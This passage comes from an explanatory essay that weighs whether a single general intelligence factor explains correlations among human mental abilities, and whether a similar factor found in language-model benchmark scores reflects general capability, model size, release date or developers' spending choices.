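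Both effects appeared, but they were small. Initial vocabulary accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences in reasoning gains, and initial reasoning for about 2 per cent of the differences in vocabulary gains. The researchers also compared mutualism with two other models, one in which changes in g drive scores on both tests and one in which reasoning helps vocabulary but not the reverse. On a common measure of misfit, where values below 0.08 are acceptable, mutualism scored 0.000, the g model 0.107 and the one-way model 0.099.

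I would not put too much weight on this result.

A g model built from only two tests is crude, and the researchers did not change one ability to see whether the other changed. Measurement error could also produce some of the effect. Among people with the same reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies are more likely to have scored below their true reasoning ability, so they will tend to improve on the retest even if vocabulary does not help reasoning. The tests were fairly reliable, at about 0.9, which keeps this bias small, but the effects were small too. Kievit and colleagues think it most likely that g and mutual help both operate.

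They also describe evidence against mutualism, apparently from two papers by the psychologist Gilles Gignac. If abilities start out unrelated, as mutualism proposes, g should become stronger during childhood, but its structure was fairly stable from age two and a half to ten. The correlations left among narrower abilities after accounting for g also fitted g theory better than mutualism.

The first finding rules out only a slow version of mutualism. When van der Maas and colleagues raised the help between abilities in their simulation from 0.05 to 0.065, g reached full strength very early, before average ability had started to climb, and then stayed stable. The second finding depends on which abilities help which, since mutualism with equal help between all pairs gives the same correlations as a one-factor model. This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute, but it also makes a good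 fit weaker evidence for it. The theory's proposers accept that a strong g in infancy would be a problem for it, and that the best way to refute it would be to find something measurable that correlates perfectly with g. Researchers have tried brain size, nerve speed and working memory, and none has turned out to be the single cause.

### Genetic evidence

The heritability of g, which its defenders often point out, does not show that g is a single thing. A trait is heritable if genetic differences account for part of the differences between people. Van der Maas and colleagues cite twin studies that put the heritability of cognitive tests, IQ and g between 0.5 and 0.8, while Shalizi prefers an estimate of 0.34 for IQ. To show that a heritable score need not measure a single thing, Shalizi imagines adding a person's height to the level of triglycerides, a type of fat, in their blood. Both are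 heritable, so the sum is too, but the sum is not a biological trait.

A general genetic factor, meaning that the same genetic differences affect many abilities, is compatible with a single general ability, but also with mutualism, Thomson's model and process overlap theory. In the two-ability example of mutualism, suppose that entirely separate genes influence the two limits, to the same degree. A gene that raises the first limit also raises the second ability, because the first ability helps the second. The genetic influences on the two adult abilities therefore correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is again 0.55 for *m* = 0.3. In Thomson's model, a gene that improves one element improves performance on every test that draws on it, and in process overlap theory a gene that improves an executive process has the same effect.

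Mutualism has more difficulty explaining why tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by letting the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09. They acknowledge that correlated limits undermine the idea of their model, which was to do without a shared cause. Still, these correlations are far weaker than one dominant cause would produce.

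*More Than “Just 1 g”?* draws on four genetically informed studies and finds stronger direct genetic influences on tests of acquired knowledge than on tests of reasoning with new problems. It proposes that the general correlation among abilities has two sources. One builds up from the separate abilities and is associated mainly with knowledge, while the other is a general influence that acts on those abilities and is associated mainly with reasoning. If this is right, g partly summarizes the separate abilities and partly affects them.

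### Does a general ability explain the correlations?

The correlation between abilities therefore doesn't establish that a single general ability lies behind it. Shalizi compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which may show the right time but is no evidence of it. Critics haven't ruled out a single general ability, and a mixture of causes is also possible, which van der Maas and colleagues also consider plausible.

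These three alternatives give little support to the view that mental skills are unrelated. All are attempts to explain the positive manifold, and all include real connections between abilities, through shared elements, help during development or shared executive processes. They drop only the assumption that someone who improves one ability must be improving a general ability that raises the rest.

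If there is a single general ability, raising it improves performance on every test that depends on it, while practice that improves only the specific part of one test does not improve performance on the others. In the sampling model, training for one test helps with another only if it improves elements that both tests use. If training improved all 400 elements behind test A equally, test B would gain 60 per cent as much as A, because it shares 240 of them. Training that improved only the other 160 would leave B unchanged.

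Under process overlap theory, improving someone's executive processes would raise their scores on many kinds of test, especially if those processes had been limiting their scores. Improving their mental rotation would mainly help with spatial tests.

In the two-ability example of mutualism, raising one ability's limit by 2 points eventually raises that ability by 2.2 points and the other by about 0.7. But the final levels don't depend on where the abilities started, so a course that raises a child's current level without changing any limit or how much the abilities help each other would have no lasting effect on either.

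A high g loading is also a poor guide to which ability to train. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated sixteen abilities, one of which strongly helped the other fifteen, and then reversed the links so that the fifteen strongly helped it. That ability had the highest g loading both times, but training it would improve the others much more in the first case.

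## Does the general factor carry over to AI systems?

The third step of the reply to Kelly places machines on the dimension that psychologists found in people. This step needs its own evidence even if a single general ability explains the human correlations, because g describes how members of one population differ. For example, nearly every adult can speak in sentences, so this ability hardly affects the correlations between test scores, although it is one of the largest differences between people and other apes.

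### Differences within a species and between species

Some people who worry about superintelligence make the same point with pigeons. Some pigeons fly faster or turn more tightly than others, so a researcher could give a flock a battery of flying tests and extract a "Fly-Q". The Fly-Q would be little help to someone trying to build the first aeroplane, because that person needs to know how birds stay up at all, which every pigeon in the flock can do.

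On this view, the better evidence for general intelligence comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species share about 95 per cent of their DNA, and human brains are only about three times as large, yet humans build dams, prove theorems and land probes on Mars. Evolution can't have prepared humans for each of these tasks separately, since our ancestors never did some of them, such as landing probes. The tasks probably share some mental work, and whatever made our ancestors better at that work made us better at all of them.

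This is a stronger argument for general intelligence than the one from test scores, but it compares only two species, which differ in many ways. Language might explain much of the gap by letting each generation build on what earlier ones learned. The comparison also suggests that humans have something that helps with a great many tasks, but it doesn't show how to measure how much of it a machine has.

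"General intelligence" can therefore mean the ability to learn many kinds of task, which nearly all humans have, or the dimension along which humans differ. People who confuse the two may picture a superintelligence as a person with an IQ of 900. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this person would be 53 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve all the way up, the highest among eight billion people should be about 195, so an IQ of 900 doesn't correspond to any position among other people.

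Researchers have also found general factors within other species. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), cite studies of orangutans, dogs and deer, and Krakauer cites one of mice. These findings make it less likely that g is just a product of schooling. But finding a general factor in both dogs and people doesn't put them on a common scale, just as finding one in each of two human populations doesn't.

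### Would machines have a general factor of their own?

AI systems don't share an architecture as humans do, so it isn't obvious that a g factor would appear even among them. If one system plays Go, another drives a car and a third translates French, and each scores 100 at its own task and 0 at the other two, the correlation between any two of the tasks is −0.5, the opposite of a positive manifold.

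The suggestion that computation could serve as g rests on a comparison with the brain. Neurons have much the same design throughout one person's brain, but the design varies slightly between people. Someone with better neurons might therefore do better at everything, which would help explain why g correlates even with reaction speed. Similarly, all of a language model's skills depend on the same network and training run. If the comparison holds, a general factor should appear among systems built this way, even if it disappears when researchers add Go programs and cars to the sample.

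Researchers can check by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, as the test battery.

### What the benchmark scores show

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors. One, which they called comprehension, dominated the others and correlated strongly with model size, as Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The statistical model also fitted poorly, perhaps because 29 language models are very few for 27 tasks.

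Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. They used 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human test batteries.

Part of this difference comes from the tests. Many of them had hundreds of questions, and language models don't get tired, so there was less measurement error to weaken the correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The battery also had no spatial tests, which made it less varied, and similar tests correlate more closely. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, because a model may do well on a test by having learned the material in training rather than by solving new problems.

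Newer analyses have found a general factor at least as strong. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed scores on widely used benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026 that includes tests of paid professional work. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) analyses fewer models but uses far more measures, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks, which most batteries leave out.

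| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | 14 | 950 | 80% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 82% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Some come from factor analysis and others from the first principal component, which tends to give higher figures. Zhu also counts the same model at different reasoning-effort settings as separate test-takers. Still, all the percentages are well above the 40 to 50 per cent that is typical for humans.

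Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets a lower figure from a more varied set of tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into a single score. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component of the data behind the index captures only about half the variance. The benchmarks include understanding videos, operating a computer and running a simulated factory, so the strength of the general factor probably depends on how varied the tests are. Even so, a model's rank on one kind of benchmark is a good guide to its rank on others. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

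The second component in Epoch's data is barely distinguishable from noise, but it has a recognisable pattern. Models score high on it if they are good at working through tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Krakauer thinks the general factor has begun to weaken as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 80 per cent among seven models released in the following months, and to 64 per cent among four released after that.

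Krakauer acknowledges that the last figure is very weak evidence. When he randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period, the first component still reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with only four models. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 shows no such collapse, although it uses different benchmarks.

### Why do the scores rise together?

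One possible reason benchmark scores correlate across AI models is that AI has improved steadily over time. A 2019 model does worse than a 2025 model at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will tend to correlate in a sample that includes models from both years, even if the skills they test are unrelated.

Krakauer corrected for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model fell above or below it. Across five benchmarks and 19 models, the first component's share of the variance dropped from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. So models that did unusually well for their time on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

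Zhu made a similar correction and found that the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 33 percentage points. Progress over time seems to explain some of the general factor, but probably not most of it.

Model size is another candidate. Size is measured by the number of parameters, the values that are adjusted during training. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor in their data, which rose most steeply among models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Kearns examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.64. After he removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average fell to 0.48, about the same as in humans.

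Kearns calls the general factor an illusory stand-in for a system's size. In his standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the common variance. When he added size to the analysis and rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship with ability, he found three factors instead, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 per cent. But rescaling alone also produced three factors, with shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the disappearance of the single factor doesn't show that it was only measuring size.

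In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 AI models from the same leaderboard. A statistical model with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark fitted the data well. The general factor rose with model size at nearly the same rate regardless of submitter or architecture, while the relationship between size and ordinary benchmark scores varied much more.

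If size explained the whole general factor, it would be odd to call the factor illusory. Size would be the kind of measurable cause of g that psychologists have looked for without success, and it would support the idea that computation plays the role of g. However, a common cause isn't necessarily a general ability. A school with more money may teach both mathematics and music better, even if learning one doesn't help with the other. Similarly, a larger network might have room for more separate skills.

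Shared training data could also contribute. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few original models. If two benchmarks draw on some of the same material, a model that has learned more of it will do better on both, much as in Thomson's sampling model.

### One ability or many?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

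The second world could produce a general factor. Suppose three companies spend $10 million, $20 million and $30 million on each of ten skills. Each skill depends only on the money spent on it, so training in one never helps another. The company that spends the most will have the best model at all ten, and any two skills will correlate perfectly. A statistician would find a general factor that measured the companies' budgets and explained 100 per cent of the variance.

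Epoch takes the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and other multi-step tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to do if general improvements were enough. Neither point is decisive, because specialised training might also improve other skills.

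One way to tell the deep world from the contingent world would be to test models on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for. Scores should closely follow general capability in the deep world, but there would be no reason to expect this in the contingent world. Outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so it is hard for them to tell which benchmarks are unusual.

The tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted from clinical psychology come fairly close. The researchers gave ten models visual and verbal pattern puzzles, a search task and a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, as expected in the deep world. But scores on the picture version of the pattern puzzles had almost no correlation with those averages (0.09). Ten models are too few to settle the matter,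 and developers may have trained on similar puzzles.

An experiment would be more informative. A developer could take two copies of a model, give one extra training in law, and then test both on law, chemistry and programming. If only the legal scores improved, and extra training in other subjects had similarly narrow effects, the correlations between benchmarks would have to come mostly from developers improving their models in every subject at once.

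Whether the general factor in AI systems depends on developers' choices affects how far anyone can rely on it to predict what a model will do. Zhu left out each benchmark of professional work or tool use in turn and predicted it from a model's average on the other eleven. The average accounted for 77 per cent of the differences between models, and replacing it with three factors raised this only to 81 per cent. Such predictions can succeed either way, but if the factor does depend on developers' choices, they should fail for abilities that no developer has paid to improve.

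### Is it the same dimension as in humans?

A test can put language models and people on one scale only if it measures the same thing in both. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a test's long record with people doesn't establish that it measures the same thing in machines.

Haznitrama and colleagues found signs that the general factor may not carry over to AI systems. In their search task, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. People mostly had trouble remembering where they had looked. When they were given a record of their earlier moves, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. The models had this record from the start, yet several failed to use it and scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. A low score on this task therefore suggests poor memory in a person but a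 different problem in a model.

The researchers also compared which versions of the tasks were hardest for people and for models. People largely agreed with one another, with a typical correlation of 0.79. For eight of the ten models, the correlation with the human pattern was near zero or negative, so they didn't tend to struggle on the same versions as people, and some did relatively better on the versions people found harder. The exceptions were the two strongest models in the study, GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79). More capable models may be starting to find the same things difficult as people do, but ten models and eleven people are too few to establish a trend.
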